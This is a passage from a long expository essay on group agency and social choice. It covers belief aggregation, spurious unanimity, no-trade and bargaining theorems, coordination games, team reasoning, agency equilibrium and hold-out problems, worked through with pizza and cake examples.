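Prizes that matter to only one member show what goes wrong when beliefs differ. Suppose John thinks the cake is more likely to be red, and David thinks it is more likely to be green. The robot can promise John a slice if the cake is red or a slice if it is green, and David doesn't mind which. John prefers the first promise, so a group that respects its members must prefer it too, which means the group must think red more likely. If the slice is for David, the same argument means the group must think green more likely. It can't think both, so it has to give one man's wishes no weight.

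Critch and Russell's plan avoids this because it never needs a group probability. It uses John's beliefs to judge what John will get, and David's to judge what David will get. The drawback is that the pair has no opinion of its own about the cake.

Letting the group have gaps in its preferences helps less than we might hope. Suppose each member has a range of probabilities, like Bewley's decision-maker, who moves only if the move is better under every probability in her range. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) describes an earlier result that the group's range must lie inside the range of every member whose preferences count. If John's range for red is 50% to 90% and David's is 10% to 60%, the group can use 50% to 60%. If the ranges don't overlap, the group must ignore somebody's preferences.

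Nakamura then lets members treat some probabilities as more plausible than others, and the requirement becomes stricter. The group can give weight to every member only if at least one probability is among the most plausible for all of them. If John finds 52% most plausible and David finds 50% most plausible, the group must ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure nearly as plausible as his own.

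### Agreeing for opposite reasons

All these results require the group to follow its members whenever they agree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that it shouldn't always do so. In their example, two gentlemen plan to fight a duel at dawn, and either can back down. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for not fighting and −5 for losing, which is fatal, so each man will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths. Both want to fight, because each is at least 85% sure he will win.

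Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The men want opposite results and hold conflicting beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. If they agreed about their chances, at least one of them would back down.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members only when the members agree on the probabilities of all the outcomes. If a group maximises expected utility and meets this weaker condition, its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are weighted averages of theirs. Slightly stronger conditions ensure that no weight is negative. If the two gentlemen have equal weights, the sum of their utilities is −4 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel.

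A group that averages its members' beliefs can fail to update on new evidence as a single person would. If John thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and David thinks it is 10% likely, their average is 50%. They then see a smear on the box that both consider twice as likely with a red cake as with a green one. John's probability rises to about 95% and David's to about 18%, so the new average is 56%. A single person who started at 50% would now be at 67%. Buchak (2014) and her co-authors extend to groups a standard argument that anyone who departs from the usual rule of updating can be offered bets that are certain to lose them money.

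The pair can avoid this by averaging geometrically, which for two colours means multiplying the men's odds and taking the square root. Before they see the smear, John's odds for red are 9 to 1 and David's are 1 to 9, so the pair's are even. The smear doubles each man's odds, to 18 to 1 and 2 to 9. These multiply to 4, whose square root is 2, so the pair's odds are now 2 to 1, or 67%, the same as if they had updated their even odds directly. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that if a group's rule is continuous and respects unanimity in a minimal way, the group can both maximise expected utility and update correctly, but only by combining values in a weighted sum and beliefs geometrically. So a group can have a single set of beliefs and update it correctly, as long as it is willing to overrule its members on some questions where they all agree.

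### Does a bet make the group better off?

Most groups that trade never form a common opinion, so we also need a way to judge individual exchanges. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two mathematically identical exchanges. In the first, Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap fruit. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and they each bet a dollar on it. Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while Alice and Bob can have different tastes without either being wrong.

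The no-betting condition has two parts. Everyone the exchange affects must prefer it by their own beliefs, and some single probability must make all of them prefer it. Ann would gain from the bet only if the chance of expensive oil were above one-half, and Bill only if it were below, so no single probability would make both prefer the bet. The cake plan fails for the same reason, since John would need the chance of red to be above two-thirds and David would need it to be below one-third.

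Two people can want the same deal even if they disagree about how likely it is to succeed. Agnes has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the initial $1 million if it failed. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he doesn't mind risk and will invest the $1 million in return for half the profit. They would still want the deal if both thought the chance was 90%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

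The single probability needn't be one that any member holds, or even lie between their beliefs, because Gilboa and colleagues allow that everyone may be wrong. An observer can therefore check the second part of the condition from the members' utilities alone. In the later *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson say that the condition may be too narrow for people who don't have exact probabilities. Spurious unanimity can still occur among such people. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians reach a spurious agreement even though they have the same set of beliefs.

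Groups can agree on their own rules for conflicting reasons too. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone favours a two-thirds rule, because each side expects to win under it.

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, argues for counting bets as improvements. He sees no good reason for society to stop two adults from trading if they know they are trading only because they disagree and nobody else gets hurt. He also doubts that we can separate beliefs from tastes. A man who thinks red is 90% likely makes the same choices as one who thinks it is 50% likely but enjoys cake nine times as much when the outcome is red. If we would let the second man trade, Duffie asks, why should we stop the first?

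*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* replies that choices aren't our only evidence. We can also ask people what they believe, argue with them, and watch them change their minds. Opening the box would change what John believes about the cake, but not how much he likes pepperoni.

Crès and Tvede (2018) defend bets in a different way in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*. They imagine a regulator who follows three rules. She approves every improvement among people with the same beliefs. If she approves several unrelated trades of this kind, she also approves them as a package. If she approves a package of two unrelated trades, she also approves each by itself. They prove that she must then approve every trade that all its parties want, including pure bets.

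Adding two people to the oil example shows how this works. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and will be almost penniless if oil is cheap. Djal shares Bill's beliefs and will be almost penniless if it is expensive. Cai buys insurance from Ann, and Djal buys it from Bill. The regulator approves both trades, so she approves them as a package. But the package leaves each person with the same money as if Ann had bet with Bill, and Cai and Djal had insured each other. The package therefore also counts as those two trades, and when she separates them she has to approve the bet.

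The proof depends on describing a package only by what each person gains and loses. A regulator who could also see who had traded with whom could approve the insurance and refuse the bet. But she often can't see those pairings in a large anonymous market, and Duffie points out that it is hard to tell why two people are trading even when they are known.

A spurious agreement counts as an improvement for the group under the ordinary definition, since that definition uses only the members' own preferences, and a group that forbids its members to bet will leave them worse off by their own judgment. But such an agreement is poor evidence that the group acts on a picture of the world, as the goals standard requires. No single opinion about the duel would make both gentlemen want to fight it, so we can't explain the pair's choice by attributing a belief to the pair.

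### Before, during and after

People's beliefs may also differ because they have seen different things. Suppose a cake may be red, green or blue. John has learned that it isn't red, and thinks green and blue equally likely. David has learned that it isn't blue, and thinks green and red equally likely. The baker offers each man either half a cake for certain or a whole one if the cake is green. Both think green is 50% likely, so the gamble is worth 15 on average, and both prefer the certain half. But if they shared what they had learned, they would know that the cake is green.

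*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this kind of objection to the weaker condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. The men agree on the relevant probability, so the condition requires the group to follow them, even though both would choose differently if they talked. A planner who knew their beliefs well enough to apply the condition would also know enough to pool their information.

When members have private information, whether a change is an improvement can depend on when we judge it. In 1983 the economists Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson distinguished three stages: ex ante, before any member learns their private information; interim, after each member has learned their own but not the others'; and ex post, after everything is known.

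Suppose the baker will deliver one cake, and is equally likely to take it to John's house or David's. Each man has an expected utility of 15. If they agree to share, each is certain of 20, so the agreement is an improvement. Now suppose the baker phones John to say that the cake is coming to his house. David knows about the call but not what the baker said. David would still like to share, but John would lose 10 by agreeing. Once the cake arrives, whoever receives it would lose 10 by sharing. The agreement is therefore an improvement only before either man learns where the cake is going.

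A change that helps everyone whatever the facts turn out to be is also an improvement for everyone when judged at an earlier stage, because an average of gains is a gain. The reverse isn't true, as the cake shows. So the earlier we judge, the more changes count as improvements, and the harder it is for a plan to be efficient.

Holmström and Myerson also took into account that a plan may rely on what members report, and that members will report truthfully only if the plan gives them a reason to. They thought efficiency should be judged at the middle stage when members already know their private facts. Among plans that give people a reason to be truthful, a plan is efficient at that stage only if it can never be common knowledge that everyone would prefer another such plan. Someone who knows all the facts may see an improvement that the members miss. The members aren't necessarily being irrational,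 because it may be that none of them can know the others would gain.

### Why an offer can be bad news

If John offers to share the cake after taking the baker's call, David should refuse, because John would make the offer only if the cake were going to David. John therefore gains nothing by offering.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result of this kind in 1982. They assumed that traders have a common prior, meaning they all start with the same probability distribution before they receive private information. They also assumed that the traders don't like risk for its own sake and have already divided their goods efficiently. When private information then arrives, it can't be common knowledge that everybody expects to gain from a trade. As Duffie puts it, traders who have common knowledge that they differ only in their information will not choose to trade.

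Suppose John and David each have a closed box containing one to six slices of pizza, with each number equally likely. Each looks in his own box, and they swap boxes if both agree. A man with six slices never agrees. A man with five could gain only by getting six, and nobody with six will swap, so he has no reason to agree either. The same reasoning then applies to four, three and two. A man with one slice is happy to swap, but only someone else with one slice will swap with him.

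The general proof starts by supposing it is common knowledge that both men expect to gain from a certain trade. Then, before either of them learned anything, they could have improved on their division by planning to make that trade whenever those circumstances arose. But the division was already efficient, so no improvement was possible.

The assumptions matter. If John prefers pepperoni and David has pepperoni in his box, they may have a reason to swap that doesn't depend on who knows more. Duffie gives the desire for insurance as one reason it can be rational to trade with people who are better informed. The theorem doesn't rule out the original cake bet either, because John and David don't have a common prior. Each knows what the other believes and thinks the other is wrong.

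If members keep betting against each other even though they don't need insurance and have the same tastes, they probably don't have a common prior, or don't reason about each other as the theorem requires. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* treats the large volume of trade in financial markets as evidence that people's beliefs differ.

### Gains that honest people would find

Private information about tastes can also block a trade that would help both sides. Suppose John has a jar of anchovies and David might buy it. The jar is worth somewhere between $0 and $10 to each man, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only his own value. They should trade whenever the jar is worth more to David than to John.

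They might each write down a price and, if David's is at least as high as John's, trade at the average. But David has a reason to write down less than the jar is worth to him, and John has a reason to ask for more. In one well-known equilibrium of this game, where neither can do better by changing his approach, John asks for two-thirds of his value plus $2.50, and David offers two-thirds of his plus about 83 cents. If the jar is worth $4 to John and $6 to David, John asks for $5.17, David offers $4.83, and they don't trade. They trade only when the jar is worth at least $2.50 more to David than to John.

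In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee that a buyer and a seller trade whenever the buyer values the goods more, if both take part voluntarily, act on their own interests, and get no money from outside. The theorem assumes that the two people's values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges, so neither can be sure that trade would produce a gain.

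To keep David honest, the price he pays can't depend on what he says the jar is worth to him. If they are to trade whenever he values it more than John does, he should pay John's value, since buying is worthwhile for him only above that point. Likewise, John should receive David's value. If John values the jar at $4 and David values it at $6, David pays $4 and John receives $6, so somebody else has to put in $2. On average over all possible values, an outsider would have to contribute about $1.67, which is as much as the men gain from trading.

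Without an outsider, the men lose some of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when values are evenly spread, no procedure does better than the exchange of written prices. On average, it gets the men about 84% of the gains they would make if each knew what the jar was worth to the other.

This weakens the case in *Why Not Subagents?* for filling gaps by contract. Without a lottery, the contract for the shared pizza helped David only if he didn't like anchovy too much, and he could hide how much he liked it. A group may fail to find an available gain because nobody can tell who is bluffing, even when its members want the gain and know that one might exist.

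### Almost common knowledge

Members who agree about everything that matters and want the same step may still be unable to take it, because they can't be sure the others will act too. The economist Ariel Rubinstein described such a case, now known as the e-mail game, in 1989.

Suppose that on half of all evenings, a pizzeria across town has a sausage special for two. If both men go, each gains 4, but a man who goes alone loses 6. On other evenings, neither gains by going. Only John can see the pizzeria's sign from his window. When the special is on, his phone automatically sends David a message. David's phone confirms receipt, John's phone confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each man can see how many messages his own phone has sent.

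If the special isn't on, John stays at home. If David gets no message, the special almost certainly isn't on, so he stays at home too.

Now suppose John knows that the special is on, but gets no confirmation. Either his message was lost or David's reply was. A lost message is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. So the chance that David has heard nothing and is staying at home is just over one-half. Even if David would go if he got the message, John would lose about 1 on average by going, so he stays at home.

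David faces much the same decision. He has John's message but no answer to his own confirmation. The confirmation probably got lost, in which case John is in the position just described and is staying at home. So David stays at home too. The same argument applies to any number of messages. After twenty, both men know that the special is on, and both know that both know, through many levels. But they never reach common knowledge, and neither goes.

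Rubinstein thought this paradoxical, because it is hard to believe that real people would stay at home after twenty messages. The result depends on the loss from a lone trip being larger than the gain from a joint one, and on the phones sending confirmations automatically. If John's phone sent one message and David's never replied, each could go whenever he knew about the special. John would then have a 99% chance of gaining 4 and a 1% chance of losing 6, for an average gain of 3.9. The extra confirmations do harm because each man has to worry about whether his last one arrived.

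If the men saw the sign together, it would be common knowledge that the special was on. It would make sense for each man to go if he expected the other to go, and to stay home if he expected the other to stay, so common knowledge makes the joint move possible but doesn't guarantee it.

John and David's waiter avoids the problem. He collects both answers before changing the pizza, so neither man ever has to move alone. That is partly why the veto rule needs so little in the way of shared knowledge, compared with the other ways of describing a group as an agent:

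| The group as | What its members must believe or know | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A committee whose members each have a veto | Each knows how he ranks the options on offer; they need no beliefs in common | Members can approve a step for conflicting reasons, such as a duel |
| One maximiser with fixed welfare weights | All use the same probabilities | Members prefer a plan that includes bets, and the weights shift |
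| A maximiser whose weights follow the members' predictions | All have common knowledge of the plan and of each other's beliefs, and still disagree | Members learn from each other's opinions or misstate their own |
| One agent with pooled beliefs and pooled values | All report their beliefs and values truthfully, and accept that the group may overrule a unanimous preference | The group must ignore somebody |
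| A bargainer that finds every available gain | Each knows what a trade is worth to the others, or an outsider pays for honesty | Some trades that would help everyone don't happen |
| One body that makes a joint move | All have common knowledge of the opportunity, or someone reliable collects their answers and acts for them | Each stays put for fear of moving alone |

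## How can members make a move that none can make alone?

Without a waiter to collect their answers, John and David can miss an improvement even when they have common knowledge of everything relevant to it. Suppose they agreed to meet for dinner but forgot to say where, and they can't contact each other. There are two pizzerias in town. Each man's utility is 2 if they meet at the better one, 1 if they meet at the worse one, and 0 if they miss each other. If both are on their way to the worse pizzeria, switching together to the better one would be a Pareto improvement. But neither can bring this about alone, because if only one of them switches, they miss each other and both get 0.

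Game theorists call this situation Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, discuss it alongside two better-known games. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can go after a hare. The prisoner's dilemma is like the washing-up after dinner, where each man can help or slip away.

| Game | Both take the joint option | Only one man does | Neither does |
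|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | 2 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| Stag Hunt | 9 each | 0 for him, 8 for the other | 7 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 0 for him, 5 for the other | 1 each |

In every row, going from the last column to "both" helps both men, but neither can make the move alone. In Hi-Lo, the difficulty is settling on the same move, and once they have, neither wants to change. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can easily see which joint move is better but have trouble keeping to it. John does better by leaving whatever David does. He gets 5 instead of 3 if David stays to wash up, and 1 instead of 0 if David leaves.

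A promise doesn't help with the washing-up unless something enforces it. As *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains for a similar pair of workers, each gains by breaking a non-binding agreement whether he expects the other to keep it or break it. A fine of more than 2 for leaving would be enough. The payoff from leaving would then be less than 3 if David stays and less than 0 if he doesn't, so both men would stay, and both would want to agree to the fine.

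Nobody needs a fine in Hi-Lo, but Gold and Colman conclude that the standard assumptions of game theory give neither man a reason to choose the better pizzeria, although nearly everyone does so in experiments. John has a reason to go there only if he expects David to, and David is in the same position. John can't solve this by assuming, because he knows nothing about David's plans, that David is equally likely to go to either pizzeria. On that assumption the better one gives John 1 on average and the worse one 0.5, so he would choose the better one. But David can work this out and would certainly go there too, which contradicts the assumption.

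Caring about each other makes no difference in Hi-Lo, because both men always get the same payoff and any weighted average of the two equals that payoff. It would solve the washing-up problem, though. If each man counted the other's payoff as much as his own, John would stay whatever David did, because staying gives a total of 6 rather than 5 when David stays, and 5 rather than 2 when David leaves.

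A phone call would solve Hi-Lo, because John has no reason to mislead David about where he is going, but it might not solve the Stag Hunt. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever he plans to do himself, since a man who hunts hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 otherwise. So when John says he will hunt the stag, David learns only that John wants David to hunt it, which David already knew.

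### Agents that form on some evenings

Standard game theory treats each person as a separate decision-maker. *Agency Equilibrium* (Newton 2019) lets people sometimes decide together. In each possible state of the world, the people are divided into agents, and each person belongs to exactly one. John and David might be a single agent and Mia another in one state, while all three might be separate agents in another. Everyone knows which agent they belong to, but they may not know how the others are grouped.

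Newton assumes that people who form an agent pool their information. If John has learned that a cake isn't red, and David that it isn't blue, together they know whatever follows from both facts. The agent then chooses an action for each member. Each agent has a payoff function, which for a person acting alone is his own. A set of plans is an agency equilibrium if no agent, in any state, could raise its expected payoff by changing its members' actions while everyone else's plans stay the same. If people never group together, this is the usual equilibrium for games with private information.

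A three-player Hi-Lo game shows the effect that the possibility of joint decisions can have. John, David and Mia each choose between two pizzerias. Anyone who meets at least one of the others gets 2 at the better pizzeria or 1 at the worse one, and anyone who eats alone gets 0. Each of the three possible pairs forms and decides jointly with probability p, and with probability 1 − 3p no pair forms. A person deciding alone can't tell whether the other two have paired up.

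A pair will always go to the better pizzeria, because its members then get 2 each whatever the third person does. John is alone if David and Mia have paired, which has probability p, or if nobody has paired, which has probability 1 − 3p. The total probability that he is alone is 1 − 2p, so given that he is alone, the chance that the other two have paired is p/(1 − 2p).

If John goes to the better pizzeria, he expects at least 2p/(1 − 2p), since he will certainly meet any pair there. If he goes to the worse one, he can meet somebody only when nobody has paired, so he expects at most (1 − 3p)/(1 − 2p). The better pizzeria is therefore the better choice, whatever he believes about people who are alone, when

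2p > 1 − 3p, which means p > 1/5.

The same is true of David and Mia, so when p is above one-fifth, the only equilibrium is for everyone to go to the better pizzeria every evening. When p is just above one-fifth, nobody pairs up on almost 40% of evenings, and all three still go to the better pizzeria on those evenings. An observer might think they had arranged it. When p is one-fifth or below, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone who is alone goes to the worse pizzeria.

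In another of Newton's examples, even a small chance of joint action changes everyone's behaviour. Three people play a guessing game in which each wants to differ from one of the others. They may also opt out, with or without making a contribution that benefits the rest. If they always decide separately, all three opt out and nobody contributes. If there is any chance that people will act jointly and contribute, the best replies to that contribution spread from state to state, and nobody ever opts out without contributing. Like the e-mail game, this result depends on a long chain of people reasoning about what the next person knows, so the effect might be weaker in practice.

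Newton doesn't try to explain why a pair forms, or how its members come to share what they know. He cites an earlier result that payments between members can give them a reason to be honest, at least when they can transfer utility to each other. But Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about buyers and sellers implies that such payments can't always leave everyone willing to take part.

### Equilibrium without a collective payoff

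A collective payoff usually involves comparing one member's gain with another's. Newton also defines a version that avoids this by giving an agent no payoff of its own. A Pareto deviation is a change in the members' joint actions, possibly chosen at random, that raises at least one member's expected utility and lowers nobody's. In a Pareto agency equilibrium, no agent has a Pareto deviation in any state.

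A lottery can be a Pareto deviation even when none of its possible results is. Suppose leaving the other man with the washing-up were worth 7 instead of 5. If both men currently stay and get 3 each, letting either one leave would hurt the other. But if they toss a coin to decide who leaves, each expects 3.5, which is more than 3.

An agent with a payoff function can miss an improvement, even if the function rises whenever a member does better. In the same example, suppose the pair scores each final outcome by adding the square roots of the men's payoffs. Both staying scores about 3.46 and one man leaving scores about 2.65, so the pair never tosses the coin, even though tossing it would raise both men's expected payoffs.

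This problem doesn't arise when every agent maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with positive weights. Newton's first proposition is that the resulting agency equilibrium is also a Pareto agency equilibrium, because any Pareto deviation would raise the sum, so the agent would already have made it.

The proposition also helps to show that equilibria exist. Newton proves that at least one agency equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of people, actions and states are finite. His proof treats each agent, together with what it knows, as a separate player in a larger, ordinary game. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, and an equilibrium of the larger game corresponds to an agency equilibrium of the original one. This holds for any payoff functions, including weighted sums, in which case the result is a Pareto agency equilibrium.

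His other proposition is that, conversely, for any Pareto agency equilibrium there are weights that would lead each agent to choose as it does. The proof uses the line that separates what the members can reach from what all of them would prefer, as we did for John and David's division of toppings. But the weights may have to change from one state to another.

Suppose John and David always act as one agent for the washing-up, with the original payoffs. On dry evenings John leaves and David washes up, so John gets 5 and David gets 0. On wet evenings they swap roles. Both outcomes are efficient. The dry-evening choice maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs only if John's weight is at least one and a half times David's. Otherwise the sum would be higher if both stayed and got 3 each. The wet-evening choice requires David's weight to be at least one and a half times John's. No fixed weights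 satisfy both conditions, so the weights have to depend on the weather.

Critch and Russell's weights also changed with events, but the members' earlier predictions determined how they changed. Nothing similar restricts the weights here, so we learn no more from them than from the weights we found afterwards for the toppings.

Newton points out that a collective with no payoff of its own may have no preference between two of its efficient choices without being indifferent between them, as with John and David's choice between pepperoni and anchovy. His condition is weaker than the veto rule. On dry evenings David gets 0, although he would have got 1 if the pair had never formed and both men had left. This outcome counts as an equilibrium because the pair can't improve on it without hurting John. We still need to explain why David would join such a pair or stay in it. If every step has to be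 a Pareto improvement on what the men would do separately, the pair must choose something that gives each of them at least 1.

### Asking what "we" should do

Newton's pairs meet and decide together, while team reasoning is a theory of how people could reach similar results by thinking separately. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed it, and Natalie Gold has since worked on it with both Sugden and Colman. A team reasoner asks what "we" want, looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does his part, whereas someone who reasons in the usual way asks what he should do to get what he himself wants, given what others are likely to do.

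This avoids the circular reasoning in Hi-Lo. When John compares combinations of actions, meeting at the better pizzeria is best for the pair, so he goes there. He needs to believe that David is reasoning in the same way, but he doesn't first have to predict where David will go by asking where David expects him to go. For the washing-up, if the team's payoff is the sum of the men's payoffs, the best combination is again for both to stay, which gives 6.

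Bacharach wanted to allow for people who might not reason as a team. In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx (2023) explain his approach by adding a fictional coordinator to the game. The coordinator's payoff is the average of the members' payoffs, and it assigns an action to everyone who turns out to be a team reasoner. Everyone else does what suits them individually.

We can work this out for the Stag Hunt. Suppose each man is a team reasoner with probability ω, independently of the other, and a man who isn't one hunts hares. If both go after the stag, the average payoff is 9. If only one does, it is 4, and if neither does, it is 7. Telling team reasoners to hunt the stag therefore gives an expected average of

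9ω² + 4 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 7(1 − ω)² = 8ω² − 6ω + 7.

ω must be above three-quarters for this to be more than the 7 they would get from hares. So a team reasoner's loyalty is conditional, and he will go for a hare if he thinks he is probably alone.

An ordinary chooser would be more cautious. If he thinks the other man will hunt the stag with probability ω, he expects 9ω from the stag and 7 + ω from hares, so he hunts the stag only if ω is above seven-eighths. When ω is between three-quarters and seven-eighths, a team reasoner hunts the stag although he would expect more for himself from hares. At 0.8, for example, he expects 7.2 from the stag and 7.8 from hares. He accepts this because the team's plan also covers evenings when he isn't a team reasoner and gets 8 by hunting hares while the other man hunts the stag.

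Gold and Colman argue that playing one's part is rational for someone who already identifies with the group. They doubt that anyone can show it is rational to identify with the group in the first place, and suggest that the reasons for doing so may be moral.

Hi-Lo is probably the best evidence for the theory, because sympathy can't explain why people do so well at it. Another possible explanation is that the better option stands out. Gold and Colman accept that this may be part of the psychology, but it doesn't give John a reason to choose that option. The prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence. Noichl and Marx report that more than 40% of players cooperate when they play it once, but some of them may just be kind.

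It is also unclear whether team reasoners would do well over time. Noichl and Marx simulated 100 agents on a grid, mixing team reasoners with agents who followed standard game theory. Team reasoning survived when enough of the games were about coordination, but its success depended on the number and capability of the standard agents. They also describe earlier work in which team reasoners died out in one evolutionary model of the prisoner's dilemma but remained stable in a slightly different one.

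### Could a team want what none of its members wants?

Sugden sees no inconsistency in a group acting on an aim that conflicts with every member's preferences. In his example, every member prefers wine bars to pubs, but the group acts on an aim that ranks pubs higher, perhaps because the members have thought of themselves for years as a group that goes to pubs. The group then has an aim that we can't find by looking at what each member wants, which is the sort of aim the goals standard requires. But when the group leaves a wine bar for a pub, every member is worse off by their own preferences, so the move isn't a Pareto improvement.

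If a team's aims must instead always follow its members' preferences, the team can never harm all of them, but we have less reason to regard it as a separate subject. It may just be several people who have noticed that they can do better together. An aim independent of those preferences raises a practical problem, because members who think separately have to arrive at the same aim. They also have to agree on who belongs to the team, what part each plays, and when they are acting for it.

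Some researchers object to replacing personal payoffs with collective ones, even when the two agree. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* calls this the main problem with team reasoning, because it means giving up methodological individualism, here the principle that players choose what is best for themselves by their own preferences. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes the shift in more modest terms, with players reasoning from the group's point of view but still deciding as individuals.

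*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) argues that the theory is also too general. For any efficient combination of actions, we can write down a team payoff that justifies it. If John always leaves David with the washing-up, we could say that both are loyal to a team whose payoff gives much more weight to John's interests. To test the theory, we would have to specify the team's payoff before seeing what its members do, as Bacharach does with his average.

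### Hold-outs

Even when members can make a binding agreement, a member who would gain from it may hold out, delaying the agreement because he expects to get a better share by waiting.

Suppose ten neighbours each own a garden worth $10,000 to them. A builder wants all ten and would pay up to $200,000. If he buys them for $15,000 each, every neighbour gains $5,000 and he gains $50,000. But once nine neighbours have sold, the builder would pay as much as $110,000 for the last garden, because without it he can only resell the other nine for $90,000. Every neighbour would therefore like to sell last, and while they all wait, nobody sells.

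The builder could make one offer to all ten neighbours, valid only if everyone accepts by Friday. Refusing would then cost each neighbour $5,000. This works only if the neighbours believe that the builder won't come back on Monday with a better offer. He would have good reason to, since the gardens would still be worth more to him than to them.

The problem grows quickly with group size. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting the share on offer, two members agree about 90% of the time, ten about 60%, twenty about 36%, and a hundred less than 1%. Real members' decisions aren't independent, and members can make counter-offers, but these take time. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2019), in *Bottom-up approaches to achieve Pareto optimal agreements in group decision making*, note that members rarely know each other's preferences and may keep their own private because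 others could exploit that information. Existing methods for finding an efficient agreement therefore need many rounds of exchange and still can't guarantee success.

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that sensible people might agree unanimously to stop requiring unanimity, because the cost of reaching a decision rises with the number of people who must consent. They weigh this cost against the harm that a decision can do to people whose consent it doesn't need. The best rule for a given kind of decision keeps the total of the two lowest, and for many decisions that rule requires less than full agreement.

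A rule that let eight of the ten neighbours force a sale would defeat the hold-out. It would also force out a neighbour who really wouldn't part with her garden for less than $30,000, and for her the sale would not be a Pareto improvement. The others can't easily tell her from a hold-out, because both would make the same claim.

### Improvements for some of the members

Another way to avoid consulting everyone is to let a smaller group decide. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so if they order without asking Mia, switching from mushroom to pepperoni is a Pareto improvement for the two of them. But the switch makes Mia worse off, because mushroom is her favourite and pepperoni is her least favourite.

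Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues prove that if nobody is ever indifferent between two options, any option that is efficient for a subgroup is also efficient for every larger group that contains it. If it weren't, some other option would be an improvement for the larger group. Nobody in the subgroup would lose by switching to that option. Since they are never indifferent, all of them would gain, so the original option couldn't have been efficient for the subgroup.

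For John and David, pepperoni and anchovy are efficient, and both remain so when Mia joins. One proposal is to use this result in stages. People who trust each other form subgroups and work out which options are efficient for their subgroup, and the whole group then chooses from a combined list. The members never have to reveal their full preferences to people they don't trust.

The result can fail when people are indifferent. If John and David don't care whether their pizza is cut into squares or triangles, both cuts are efficient for them. If Mia joins them and prefers triangles, squares are no longer efficient for the group. This happens only when everybody in the subgroup is indifferent, which Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues think is rare in practice because larger subgroups are less likely to contain only indifferent people.

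The method is less useful when members disagree strongly. If two members have exactly opposite rankings, every option is efficient for them, and therefore for every group they belong to, so the combined list may not rule out any options. An efficient option can also be bad for outsiders. The result holds for a subgroup of one, so John's favourite pizza is efficient for any group that includes him. Mushroom also becomes efficient once Mia joins, but the pair's list would leave it out.

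Newton's example of a cartel involves people who never had a say. Three firms each decide how much to produce. Any two may secretly form a cartel, and the third can't tell whether they have. For example, the firms could be three pizzerias with no costs. The price of a pizza in dollars is 44 minus the total number produced. Each of the three possible cartels forms with probability 1/4, and no cartel forms with probability 1/4.

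| | Pizzas made by each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels are impossible | 11 | $11 | $121 |
| Cartels are possible, but none has formed | 12 | $8 | $96 |
| Two pizzerias have formed a cartel | 8 in the cartel, 12 outside | $16 | $128 in the cartel, $192 outside |

When the two members of a cartel each cut production from 12 pizzas to 8, their profits rise from $96 to $128 each, so the cut is a Pareto improvement for them. The third pizzeria gains even more, because it sells at the higher price without cutting back. But the price doubles for customers, who lose about $250 in total while the three pizzerias gain $160, so the cut is not a Pareto improvement for everyone it affects.

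The possibility of a cartel also affects output when no cartel forms. A pizzeria on its own makes 12 pizzas instead of 11, because the other two may have agreed to hold back. If they haven't, all three make more pizzas and earn less than they would if cartels were impossible, and customers benefit.

The result about subgroups doesn't apply to the cartel, because the result assumes that a subgroup chooses from all the options, and the cartel controls only its own output. Both members would do even better if the third pizzeria closed, but the cartel can't choose that.

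Newton allows each person to belong to only one agent at a time. Overlapping subgroups can cause further problems. In Aumann's older concept of strong equilibrium, every subset of people can act together, and there may be no equilibrium. Suppose any two of John, David and Mia can decide how to share 12 slices of pizza. John and David take 6 each. Mia then offers David 7 and keeps 5, and David accepts. John now has nothing, so he offers Mia 7 and keeps 5. This leaves David with nothing, so he proposes to John that they go back to 6 each. Every step is a Pareto improvement for the two people who make it, but after three steps the group is back to the original split.

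## What does an institution need, beyond consistent choices, to have goals?

John, David and Mia go in circles over their 12 slices because a different pair decides each time. If all three had to agree to every change, they would keep the first division, which gives Mia nothing, and no dealer could lead them through the cycle again. Their choices would be consistent, but it would be odd to say that the group's goal was to give Mia nothing.

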